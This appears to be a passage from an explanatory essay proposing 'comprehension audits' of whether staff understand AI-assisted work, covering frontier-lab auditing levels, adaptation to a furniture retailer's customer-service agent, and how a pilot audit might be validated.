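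Comprehension audits could be part of a broader inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how the laboratory actually works. They would need to add questions about whether staff understand their own contributions.

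### Would audits suit an ordinary company?

The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (Storey, 2026) describes programmers who get lost in their own projects as the software changes faster than the team's shared understanding of it. Bodkin and colleagues see value in adapting their audits for other organisations that develop software with AI, but warn that expert auditors are scarce.

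At the furniture retailer, a contribution might be a new refund rule or a change to the agent's instructions. The retailer could not justify 45 hours of an expert's time for each one, but if it makes ten a quarter, it could have someone question the staff for half an hour about the two or three riskiest. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house auditors, outside auditors and a mixture of the two. The retailer would probably do best with a mixture of an employee from finance who knows the business and an outside specialist who knows agents.

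The laboratory version would also miss some changes that matter to the retailer. The agent's supplier may update the underlying model, or customers may begin to order heavier furniture. No employee would have made these changes, so there would be no contributor to question. The retailer would need to audit the running operation as well, for example by asking staff every quarter why the resolution rate changed.

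The retailer also has to keep delivering wardrobes after a failed audit, whereas a laboratory can postpone a release. Lin and colleagues suggest that an organisation whose staff do not understand enough should redesign how they work with the AI, limit what it may do alone, or give responsibility to people who can handle it. The retailer could require a person to decide all refunds above £50 until its staff can explain how the agent handles them.

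### A proposal without a trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the results of a comprehension audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a pilot that cannot block a release.

One of their criteria for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90% of their ratings for individual subjects. This is easy to meet if most teams pass. If each auditor passed 95% of subjects at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

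They also acknowledge that a pilot that finds no gaps could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect gaps. The review board could help settle this by secretly including in the audit a few engineers who had never worked on the contribution and had only read an agent's summary of it. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would be measuring how well people talk about the work.
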